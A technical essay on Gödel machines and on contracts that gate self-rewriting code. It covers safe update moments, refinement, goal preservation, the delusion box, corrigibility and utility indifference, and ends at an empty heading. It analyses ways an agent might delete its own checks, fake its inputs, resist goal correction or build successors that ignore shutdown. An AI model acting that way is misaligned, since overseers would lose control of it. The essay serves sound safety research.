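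The instruction state2theorem reads a stretch of memory and adds a theorem stating what was there and when, which lets the machine use observations in its proofs. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 returns the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555, because checking the memory and reading the clock took 5,555 steps. If reading the bits would change them, the instruction does nothing. Observation can replace a lot of proving, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

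### The target theorem

A rewrite may go ahead only if the proof ends in a target theorem, which has this form:

    U(s(t1) with switchbit = 1, Env(t1))  >  U(s(t1) with switchbit = 0, Env(t1))

The machine runs switchprog if the one-bit variable switchbit is 1. If switchbit is 0, the machine leaves its code unchanged and keeps searching. The theorem therefore compares the expected utility of switching with that of continuing to search.

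The step t1 is in the near future because finding and checking a proof takes time. A theorem about the memory at the start of the search might no longer apply by the end, so the theorem has to be about the step at which the machine will decide.

The gate is the instruction check(). It first tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the right form. Then it tests whether enough time remains to set switchbit before step t1. If either test fails, nothing happens. Otherwise check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t1 has passed, and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can set the bit or start switchprog. We can write the whole procedure as a triple:

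    { the proof ends in the target theorem for switchprog and t1,
      and enough time remains before t1 }
    check()
    { switchprog has control, and at t1 switching had a higher
      expected utility than continuing to search }

The postcondition's claim about utility depends both on check(), which only compares strings of symbols, and on the proof system being sound.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that any rewrite admitted in this way is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find another one. In the proof, leaving switchbit at 0 means continuing the search, and the utility of continuing already includes the benefit of every better rewrite that the search would find later. If waiting were worth at least as much as switching, the target theorem would be false, and he argues that a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved it.

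Suppose the control routine earns points equal to the command it sends on each pass, and loses 100 points for a command outside the range 0 to 10. The readings are the whole numbers from 0 to 5, all equally likely. Then u := 2x earns 5 points per pass on average, u := min(3x, 10) earns about 6.33, and u := 10 earns 10. We assume that searching doesn't reduce the score. If the search continues, it will install u := 10 after another 100 passes.

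With 1,000 passes left, a candidate that installs min(3x, 10) and deletes the proof searcher would earn about 6,333 points. Continuing the search would earn 9,500 points, with 500 in the first 100 passes and 9,000 in the rest. The target theorem is therefore false, and a sound gate rejects the candidate even though it improves on the old routine. A candidate that installs min(3x, 10) but keeps the searcher would earn about 633 + 9,000 = 9,633 points, so the theorem is true for that candidate and the gate can admit it.

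However, "globally optimal" is a narrow claim, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would go on to do. With only 120 passes left, the candidate that deletes the searcher would earn 760 points. If the machine can prove that the search will change nothing for the first 100 passes, it can also prove that continuing earns at most 500 + 200 = 700, so the gate admits the candidate. Installing u := 10 straight away would have earned 1,200, but the machine hadn't found that rewrite yet.

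### What the proof of benefit leaves out

The gate guarantees only expected utility. In the example with 120 passes left, the machine deletes its proof searcher, and with it the gate. Schmidhuber accepts this, and gives the case of an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever as fast as possible, so the machine gains by deleting most of its slower software. In a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber (2006) repeated that each rewrite is optimal by the utility function, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". He expects that in many cases the machine will only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs.

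He also answers the worry that a harmless first rewrite might open the way to destructive ones. The expected utility of a rewrite covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof has to account for every later rewrite that the first one makes possible. Similarly, the machine can replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing only if that change counts as an improvement under the present function. Both answers are right, but they protect only what U measures. Suppose the designers had forgotten the penalty for commands outside the range and rewarded larger commands. Then u := 3x would earn 7.5 points per pass and could beat the old routine, although it violates K. A designer who wants K to hold after every rewrite has to require it separately.

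The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. For the triple above, this isn't enough, because a false axiom can be consistent with all the others. Suppose one environment axiom is that readings never exceed 3. The machine could then prove that u := 3x is better than u := 2x and install it, and a reading of 5 would break the contract.

A false axiom of this kind can do worse damage once the reading arrives. If state2theorem records the reading of 5 as a theorem, the proof system contains a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any candidate. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. If an axiom gives readings above 3 a probability of 1 in 1,000, a reading of 5 is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom.

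He also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that it can prove will not make things worse. A similar optimality theorem holds. The relaxed condition is easier to prove because a rewrite no longer has to improve anything, but it also lets the machine drop any feature that has no weight in U. If the designers forgot to give the operator's stop flag any weight in U, a rewrite that removes the flag without lowering U would pass the relaxed test. Under the strict version, that rewrite would have to raise U or be combined with a change that does.

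### Improvements that the gate must refuse

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be improvements that the machine can never prove to be improvements, and Schmidhuber says that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore them. A real machine must also ignore any improvement whose proof is too long for its time and memory.

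Rice's theorem seems to make things much worse. It states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. We can see why with K. Take any program M and consider the candidate

    M;   u := 15

where M doesn't touch u or x. If M stops, the candidate sends 15 and violates K. If M runs forever, the candidate never finishes, and so it satisfies K under partial correctness. A gate that gave the right answer for every candidate could therefore tell us whether any program M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

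Schmidhuber replies that the machine passes over rewrites whose usefulness is undecidable. He also says that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life has to deal with only a limited number of events. Usually we don't know in advance whether a provably good rewrite exists. Human researchers now work to find out, and the machine could do this itself.

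The first part of the reply seems right to me in substance, and it matters for any gate. A gate can refuse good candidates without breaking the contract, but whenever it admits a candidate, it has to be right. The point about finite lives is weaker in practice. A gate can test a routine on six possible readings one by one, with a time limit for each. But a 64-bit reading has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion a second. The question still has an answer in principle, but the gate needs a proof to reach it.

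Finding that proof may also take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to a fixed probability for each, and longer techniques have much lower probabilities. In a language with 50 instructions, a technique 10 instructions long might have a probability of 1 in 50¹⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors such as 50¹⁰. He hopes the machine will reduce these factors by rewriting its searcher, but it must use the original searcher to find the first proof that justifies a rewrite. Designers could also supply useful theorems as extra axioms, though he leaves open which ones.

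He is right that some target theorems should be much easier than others. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the few steps needed to install the change. Limited rewrites can be easier to justify than total ones for the same reason. His example is an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close, which can justify going to the supermarket now without working out the best route.

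Michael Zhang, then a doctoral student at Toronto, wrote in his notes on the paper that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", since building one must be as hard as building general AI. This is a fair point about how soon anyone could use a Gödel machine, but the theorem holds even with a poor searcher.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that approve a rewrite only if they can prove it safe, much as a Gödel machine does. They warn that a reasoning system whose axioms are too strong becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad rewrites, while one whose axioms are too weak cannot approve obviously good ones. The difficulty is greatest when an agent has to trust a successor's proofs.

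### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into a working program. He and Schmidhuber wrote in a chapter of the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011) that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built a full Gödel machine. They found three faults in the original specification. Its utility function sums over future time steps, which is awkward to program. Its target theorem mentions switchbit but doesn't say how it relates to switchprog. It also isn't obvious how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the length of the machine's life.

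Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is a description of what a program will do next, just as a call stack records how it got to where it is. The new target theorem compares two continuations from the same future state s:

    U(s, {wait until t; switchprog()})  >  U(s, {scheduler()})

The scheduler is the routine that alternates between solving problems and searching for rewrites, so the right-hand side still means continuing as before. The candidate now appears in the theorem. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber stress that the machine must take U from its present state, not from the state it is evaluating. Otherwise a candidate could score well by installing a utility function that gives higher scores.

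They suggest two ways to use the theorem. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. It can also start with a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimisation, choose a switching time far enough ahead, and run both continuations on a copy of its state. If it can't establish the inequality before that time, it discards the candidate and tries another.

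Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claim that adding a searcher to an existing program is "always harmless". Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the processing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast would make up for that. The claim depends on the utility function, because they say a badly chosen one would push the machine towards a poor program.

A second chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, followed in 2012. But Steunebrink still described the implementation as ongoing work in an interview the next year, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He had built a virtual machine called Sleight, in which running programs can inspect and change their own code, variables and call stack. He considered this part solved. He still had to describe Sleight's behaviour formally inside a program that Sleight runs,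 so that the machine could prove things about itself. He expected this to be a hard test for theorem provers, because the proofs would be about running code that contains the theorem prover and has limited resources.

Neither the 2011 chapter nor the interview reports a machine that proved a rewrite useful and then carried it out. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later outlined Holon, a system that reasons about a whole from the properties of its parts. A key requirement is that such a system can determine whether a desired property can be preserved. This is closer to checking a contract like K than to proving that a rewrite is the best thing to do. Other researchers have replaced the proof with tests, which are far easier to run but support a weaker guarantee.

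### A safe moment

Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself. If a system can also rewrite itself at any of those moments, the gate needs a test for which of them are safe.

Engineers who update software without stopping it have the same problem. The usual way to install a new version is to shut the program down, which denies service to its users in the meantime (Gupta and Jalote, 1993, *Increasing system availability through on-line software version change*). An online system instead replaces parts of the program while it runs, so the new code inherits variables that the old code set.

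Suppose the control routine works in two stages, with an intermediate variable y:

    old version:   prepare:  y := 2x      send:  u := y
    new version:   prepare:  y := x       send:  u := 2y

The new version moves the doubling into the second stage, perhaps so that y can go into a log as the raw reading. Both versions compute u = 2x and both meet K. With a reading of 5, the result depends on when the system switches:

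| Moment of the update | Value of y | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| before prepare | 5 | 10 |
| between prepare and send | 10 | 20 |
| after send | 10 | 10 |

The update is correct at the start or end of a pass, but not in the middle. The weakest precondition for the new second stage, wp(u := 2y, 0 ≤ u ≤ 10), is 0 ≤ y ≤ 5, but the old first stage leaves y = 2x, which can be as high as 10.

The update could also convert the old data. If it includes the command y := y/2, then switching in the middle leaves y = 5 and the motor receives 10. The conversion does no harm at the start of a pass either, because the new first stage overwrites y. In general, an update at a given point is safe if

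    what the old code guarantees at that point
        implies   wp(conversion; rest of the new code, Q)

where Q is the postcondition the system has to meet. This is the ordinary rule for sequences, with the old code before the update and the new code after it. The gate has to check it at every point where it allows updates, so it helps to allow only a few. Programmers often mark such update points by hand. A good place is the top of the main loop, where the program has finished one task and not yet started another.

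Another common safeguard is to check the call stack. When one function calls another, the stack records where the first must resume, so a function is still active while it is on the stack. If the system replaces an active function, the processor may return to old code written for old data, or to an address that no longer holds the same code. Many updating systems therefore wait until none of the functions being replaced is active.

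For our update, this check works only if prepare and send are two lines of one function, because the gate then has to wait until that function finishes. If they are separate functions that the main loop calls in turn, neither is on the stack between the two calls, so the check passes and the motor receives 20. The check can also be too strict. The main loop is always active, so a gate that waited for it to finish could never replace it.

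No algorithm can identify every safe moment for a rewrite. *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) gives a general definition of a valid online change and shows that validity is undecidable. For example, suppose a change is valid if the running program is then certain to reach a state that the new version could have reached on its own. If the new code first runs some program M and then resets all its variables, the change is valid exactly when M stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. The paper also gives sufficient conditions for a valid change in programs built from procedures. A system that relies on such conditions will reject some valid changes, as will a gate that requires proofs.

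Such a definition would be too weak for a controller anyway. When our update happens in the middle of a pass, the next pass overwrites both y and u, and from then on the program behaves exactly as the new version should. The change is therefore valid under that definition, even though it sent the motor a command of 20.

Hayden and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, had programmers specify what a client of the program should see before, during and after the update. Their method combines the old version, the new version and the conversion code into one merged program, which may switch versions at any permitted update point. An ordinary verification tool can then check the merged program without special support for updates. For the control routine, the tool would have to consider the path that runs the old prepare, switches, and runs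 the new send, and it would find the command of 20. The method requires both versions to be available before the update, so it suits a gate that examines a finished candidate.

Whether a rewrite is acceptable depends on the rest of the system as well as on when it happens. *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades* (McCamant and Ernst, 2003) presents an automatic check to run before a new component goes into a system. The check takes into account how the system uses the component, because the same upgrade can be right in one system and wrong in another. For instance, u := 3x would be acceptable in a system whose sensor never reads above 3. The technique doesn't require a formal specification, so it could help where nobody has written a contract, but it predicts problems and doesn't prove their absence.

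The Gödel machine has no separate test for a safe moment. Its target theorem is about switching at t1, so a bad moment lowers the rewrite's score only through U. In the scoring above, one command of 20 loses 100 points. If a rewrite gains more than that over the machine's remaining life, the machine might switch now despite the bad command, unless the search would soon find a better moment. A designer who wants no bad commands at all needs to make the safe moment a separate condition.

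### Time, authority and a way back

We can write several of the remaining conditions into the contract for the installation step. Let cell b be free space for a copy of the old routine:

    {r ↦ K  *  c ↦ K  *  b ↦ –}
    mem(b) := mem(r);   mem(r) := mem(c)
    {r ↦ K  *  c ↦ K  *  b ↦ K}

The precondition that cell b exists is a memory requirement. A time requirement can't be written the same way, because ordinary Hoare triples don't include the clock. Schmidhuber had to make time part of the machine's state and have check() compare it with t1. The gate also has to allow for its own running time. If checking a candidate takes two seconds and the sensor needs a response every second, the old routine has to keep running during the check.

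The precondition also limits the rewrite to the cells it lists, so this rewrite cannot touch the stop flag in cell s. If no rewrite's precondition ever lists the cells that hold the gate, no rewrite that the gate admits can change it. This protects against both mistakes by the candidate's author and a candidate that would gain from removing the gate.

Schmidhuber instead lets switchprog rewrite all the software, including the gate, but not the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. He argues that a fixed component can never get faster. Marcus Hutter's earlier designs used fixed proof searchers, and Schmidhuber estimates that their constant slowdowns are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His optimality theorem requires that all the software can be changed, so it no longer applies if a designer protects the gate, and the gate may stay slow. This seems a good trade for a system that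 controls a motor.

The copy in cell b is there in case the rewrite goes wrong. Steunebrink warned in the interview that when an agent modifies its own software "there may be no way back", since it might disable itself. An agent could instead apply the change to a copy and keep the original running. He saw dangers in this approach too, because it may be impossible to stop a flawed but powerful successor.

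Schmidhuber's group had earlier built learning systems with a success-story algorithm, which periodically reviewed a system's changes to itself and undid those that had not led to faster reward. The algorithm needs no proof that a change is good, only a record of what each change replaced. But it judges a change after the fact, so it can't prevent the first bad command.

Restoring the old code is also a rewrite and needs its own precondition. It has to happen at a safe moment, and it may have to convert data back. After the update to the two-stage routine, doubling y reverses the conversion y := y/2. But if the new routine is u := min(3x, 10) and the system has kept only the commands, the original readings can't always be recovered, because readings of 4 and 5 both produce the command 10. The code that decides to go back must also be intact after the first rewrite, so that rewrite must not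 have been allowed to change it or the copy in cell b.

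## Choosing the postcondition: what must still hold afterwards

A rewrite can happen at a safe moment, with a backup of the old routine, and still leave the system with code nobody wants. To prevent that, the designer has to state what must be true of the successor. The minimum requirement is that it runs. The designer might also require that it meets a fixed contract such as K, performs no worse than its predecessor, pursues the same goal, and puts its own rewrites through the same gate. These requirements get harder to state and check in roughly that order.

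"It runs" should mean that the new code finishes without a fault. K doesn't guarantee that the code finishes, and a routine stuck in a loop would leave the motor without commands. But code that runs can still be harmful, as u := 15 is, even though it always finishes without a fault. A gate for the control routine therefore needs to check both K and termination.

### When one contract can replace another

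New code may come with a contract of its own, (P', Q'), that somebody has already proved. The gate then has to decide whether a component with this contract can replace one with the old contract (P, Q). It can if both of these hold:

    P  implies  P'
    P and Q'  together imply  Q

This relation is called refinement. The new component must accept every input that the old one accepted, and on those inputs it must guarantee at least as much. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (2011) gives the same two rules for object-oriented programs, where a call to a general procedure may run a more specialised version.

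In K, P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and Q is 0 ≤ u ≤ 10. Take the replacement u := x + 2, with this contract:

    P'  =  (−2 ≤ x ≤ 8)        Q'  =  (u = x + 2)

Every reading from 0 to 5 also lies between −2 and 8, so P implies P'. For those readings the command lies between 2 and 7, so P and Q' imply Q, and the replacement passes. Q' alone would not imply Q, because a reading of 20 would give a command of 22, but callers who respect the old contract never supply that reading.

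Now take u := 3x, with the contract:

    P'  =  (0 ≤ x ≤ 3)         Q'  =  (0 ≤ u ≤ 9)

The new postcondition is tighter than the old one, so a gate that compared only postconditions would admit this code. But a reading of 4 satisfies P and not P', so the new contract does not cover it, and the code sends 12. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) gives the example of replacing a car brake that should work at any speed with one that works only below 160 km/h.

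The same paper argues that refinement is often too strict. A queue with limited capacity cannot replace an unlimited one, even though programmers routinely treat it as a special case of the unlimited queue. If a system never stores more than 100 items, a limit of 1,000 would do no harm, but the gate would still reject the change. The designer can write the limit into the original precondition, but then every caller has to respect it.

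The directions are easy to confuse because they reverse when the code stays the same and only its contract changes. *Theory of Programs* (2015) notes that we can then only strengthen the precondition and weaken the postcondition, which is the rule of consequence. A gate that applied this rule to new code would accept the brake that fails above 160 km/h.

*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) treats programs and specifications as the same kind of object, except that programs are more concrete. On this view, the program u := 2x is itself a contract that guarantees u = 2x and refines K.

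Refinement is also transitive. Suppose (P'', Q'') refines (P', Q'), which refines (P, Q). If P holds, so does P', and therefore P''. If P and Q'' hold, then P' holds too, which gives Q', and P with Q' gives Q. A gate that checked each candidate only against its predecessor's contract would therefore still enforce K, but guarantees could only accumulate. Once u := x + 2 was in service with the postcondition u = x + 2, the gate would reject a return to u := 2x, because the two differ at most readings. Comparing every candidate directly with K avoids this.

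### Performing no worse than before

K also allows u := 0, which never moves the motor. To keep the system useful, a designer could require the successor to score at least as high as its predecessor. The score might be an average over many inputs, and for a learning system it should also cover untried inputs.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, showed that a system can destroy its own ability to learn by accepting every edit that it can prove will raise its utility immediately. The result depends on capacity, which they measure as the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A guarantee of learning that applies to any source of data still holds after the edits exactly when the capacity of all the models the system could reach has a fixed upper limit. If the utility function rewards a good fit to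 the available data and gives even a slight bonus for capacity, the system can keep adding capacity without limit. Each edit then provably raises utility, but no fixed amount of data is enough for reliable learning any more.

This result is about immediate utility. A Gödel machine's utility covers the rest of its lifetime, so it would include the later loss, provided the machine could prove from its axioms that the loss would happen.

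Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two tests. The new model must belong to a family with limited capacity, chosen in advance, and its error on separate validation data must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model in the family, and τ is the improvement the designer wants. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by 5 points, say from 20% to 15%. The old model's true error was then at least 18% and the new model's is at most 17%, so the true error has fallen by at least 1 point.

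With high probability, this holds for every accepted edit, however many there are, because ε covers the whole family at once. It requires that the data keep coming from the same source and that the designer not use the validation data to choose the family or the thresholds. In the paper's simulations, the gate accepted a few early edits and then stopped at a lower test error, while systems without it kept editing and got worse on new data.

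An average can still hide a serious fault. The error rate could fall from 18% to 17% while all the remaining errors move to readings of 5, where the motor is closest to its limit, so the designer would also need K.

### Keeping the same goal

A system that chooses its own rewrites might also change its goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. A contract would hardly need a clause about goals if this were always true, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future.

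In this model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time.

Suppose an agent scores 1 on each pass when the motor gets the right command and 0 otherwise. Sensor noise limits it to half the passes, and each later pass counts for 90% of the one before. Carrying on forever is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. The agent could also install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. A successor with that function has no reason to send the right command, and we assume it never does. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would value the options as follows:

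| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whose future actions it predicts | Keep the goal | Install "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the successor's | either | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant | its present one | its own, as it is now | 5 | 5 |
| realistic | its present one | the successor's | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent installs the new utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might install the function by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because, like a Gödel machine, it evaluates its successor with its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic program would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess, whereas a realistic one would predict that using the bug would make it play worse.

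If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that acts badly after any of them would have a lower expected utility than keeping the first policy. An agent that chooses optimally would therefore not adopt such a policy, and the same argument applies at each later step.

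Like a nested triple, this postcondition describes what the successor does, so it allows harmless changes such as faster code. But the guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, whereas K covers every reading from 0 to 5. A successor may therefore contain bad instructions for other situations. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do.

A successor that serves the original goal perfectly may still be useless to its owners. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way, but afterwards it can only take one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and if it was wrong about the reward, it can no longer correct the mistake.

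A system can also change what it observes while keeping its goal and code the same. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. An agent that maximises a reward signal would use the box to set the signal to its maximum of 1. They calculate that if the agent earns 0.5 on average without the box, it would do this by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. They argue that agents rewarded for reaching a goal or for predicting their inputs would use the box too, and that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent this.

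Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly. Orseau explained why in a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent already knows whatever it would feed itself, so it learns nothing by faking its inputs. But his first design for such an agent could mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television forever.

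Ring and Orseau also describe a survival agent, which scores 1 as long as its code is identical to the original. This is about as literal as a preservation clause can be. In some environments, the agent stops exploring for good because exploration has put its code at risk, so it preserves itself perfectly but does nothing else of value.

### Letting people shut the successor down

A realistic agent also preserves any mistakes in its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist if its designers specified the wrong utility function and want to change it. The postcondition therefore needs a clause requiring the successor to remain open to correction.

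Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of this problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
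5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal utility function if nobody presses the shutdown button and a shutdown utility function if somebody does. Arbital's *Utility indifference* suggests that such an agent would write a shutdown function into its own code if it found none there. But the agent could also have a reason to prevent or cause a press. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, the chance of a press is one half, and the agent can prevent or guarantee a press at a loss of 1 utility. If shutting down has a utility of 0, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5, and preventing the press gives 9. If shutting down has a utility of 20, leaving the button alone gives 15, and causing the press gives 19.

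Setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of utility indifference, a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong. It adds a correction to the shutdown utility so that both outcomes always have the same expected value:

    correction  =  expected normal utility if nobody presses
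                   −  expected shutdown utility if somebody does

This removes any incentive to pay for or against a press, but it makes the agent indifferent to whether its successors obey. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and code that brings the machines to a safe halt costs 1 unit of normal utility:

| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction | Total if somebody presses |
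|---|---|---|---|---|
| with stop code | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| without stop code | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the stop code out. It loses 1,000 if machines keep running after a press, but the correction grows enough to offset this loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how little the agent gains by leaving the code out or how bad the failure is. Without the correction, and with an even chance of a press, including the stop code would have been worth 49.5 and leaving it out −450. So the correction that makes the agent leave the button alone also removes its reason to build obedient successors.

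The agent can also exploit the correction by arranging for the button to be pressed when the news is bad. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching it has an expected value of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal utility without a press would be 10. Because the correction gives the agent the same value when the button is pressed, the agent builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they consider the failure with successors harder.

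They trace that failure to a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that follows its normal goal exactly until someone presses the shutdown button cannot use any resources to keep its successors obedient. Requiring obedience above everything else doesn't work well either, because the agent might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the obedience requirement.

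A gate can refuse any rewrite whose successor ignores the stop flag, whatever the agent's incentives are. This seems worth doing, but it covers only changes that pass through the gate, so it would miss changes to the machinery software in the example, which is not part of the agent's own code. Soares and colleagues also warn against building a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a system smarter than its designers might find a way around the restriction.

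Later work has not settled the matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined agents that learn their reward function from people. These agents can violate each of the first four requirements if the set of reward functions they consider is wrong. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet a similar list of six requirements, given certain conditions and some physical design measures. Its agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, which encodes the shutdown behaviour, so preserving the goal also passes that behaviour on to successors. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that it claims can be applied to any goal.

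*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order, with the ordinary task last, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on safety. It proves that the resulting agent is corrigible for a single step. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent that obeys every shutdown command may still do nothing useful while it runs.

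### Keeping the same gate

The shutdown clause has to apply to successors of successors as well, and so does every other clause in the contract. This means the postcondition must include the gate. Let I be the safety condition, here that cell r holds code that meets K. Let G mean that the gate admits only rewrites that leave both I and G true. This definition mentions itself, but we can build it up in levels:

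    G(0)      is true of every gate
    G(n+1)    means that every rewrite the gate admits leaves I and G(n) true
    G         means that G(n) is true for every n

G(n) therefore guarantees that I survives the next n rewrites. If G holds and the gate admits a rewrite, then I and G(n) hold afterwards for every n, so I and G hold. That gives the contract for each rewrite:

    {I and G}  rewrite  {I and G}

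We can now prove by induction that I holds after any number of rewrites. Before the first rewrite, I and G hold because the designers have proved them from outside. Suppose both hold after n rewrites. The current gate admits only rewrites that keep both true, so they also hold after n + 1. The proof assumes that nothing changes the code without going through the gate, so the system's ordinary work between rewrites must not touch cell r or the gate.

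Now suppose the designer forgets the gate and requires only that each rewrite preserve I:

| | Code in cell r | What the gate checks | I | Further rewrites guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | u := 2x | a proof that the new state satisfies I | true | 1 |
| after rewrite 1 | u := 2x | whether the routine works for readings 0 to 3 | true | 0 |
| after rewrite 2 | u := 3x | whether the routine works for readings 0 to 3 | false | 0 |

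Rewrite 1 changes only the gate, so the control routine still meets K and the original gate accepts the change. The new gate's test then admits u := 3x, which breaks K at readings of 4 and 5. The original gate guaranteed G(1), as designed, but a long chain of rewrites needs G.

The easiest way to preserve G is to require that the gate's code not change. A designer could also allow a stricter gate, one that refuses everything the present gate would refuse in the same state. This would permit a gate that refuses every rewrite, which keeps I true forever but prevents any further improvement. If the new gate admits rewrites that the old one would refuse, someone must prove that those rewrites also preserve I and G.

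### What one before-and-after pair cannot express

Consider the successor u := 10 − 2x. As the reading rises from 0 to 5, its command falls from 10 to 0, so it meets K while slowing the motor exactly when it should speed up. We could require that a higher reading never produces a lower command. But this compares two runs of the code, and an ordinary triple describes one run at a time. Relational Hoare logic extends the triple to pairs of runs:

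    {x1 ≤ x2}   C ~ C   {u1 ≤ u2}

The old routine u := 2x satisfies this. The new one fails, because readings of 1 and 2 give commands of 8 and 6. The two programs don't have to be the same, so a gate can also compare a successor with its predecessor. It could require, for example, that their commands differ by at most 1 for equal readings. Then min(3x, 10) would fail at a reading of 2, where it sends 6 and the old routine sends 4.

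Ordinary Hoare logic can also handle a fixed number of runs. The prover makes a copy of the program for each run, gives each copy its own variables, and proves a triple about the copies in sequence. Hyper Hoare logic can express more because its conditions describe whole sets of runs. For example, a condition can express that some run reaches a certain result.

A promise about an endless future is a different problem. An invariant can guarantee that a control loop always keeps its commands within bounds. But suppose the operator needs to know that after someone sets the stop flag, the motor will eventually stop. However long the motor has kept running, it might still stop later, so no finite part of a run can show that the loop has broken the promise. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", and can state the promise directly:

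    always (stop flag set  implies  eventually u = 0)

Trace-based Hoare logics keep the form of the triple but let the postcondition describe the whole run, even if the run never ends. For a motor, a deadline is probably more useful than a guarantee that it eventually stops. If the motor must stop within 10 passes, a counter can track the passes, and an ordinary invariant can require that the counter never goes above 10 while the motor is running.

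None of these logics can express an effect that no variable records. The successor u := 10 might overheat the motor, but if the state has no variable for temperature, no formula about the state can distinguish a cool motor from an overheated one. The designer can add a temperature sensor, but the contract then covers the sensor's reading, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box shows how a system might control the reading instead of the temperature.

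Soares and colleagues describe a real case of an unrecorded effect. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used genetic algorithms to design an oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. This circuit would have met a postcondition that required only an oscillating output, but it would presumably have stopped working once someone turned the computers off.

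## Replacing the proof checker

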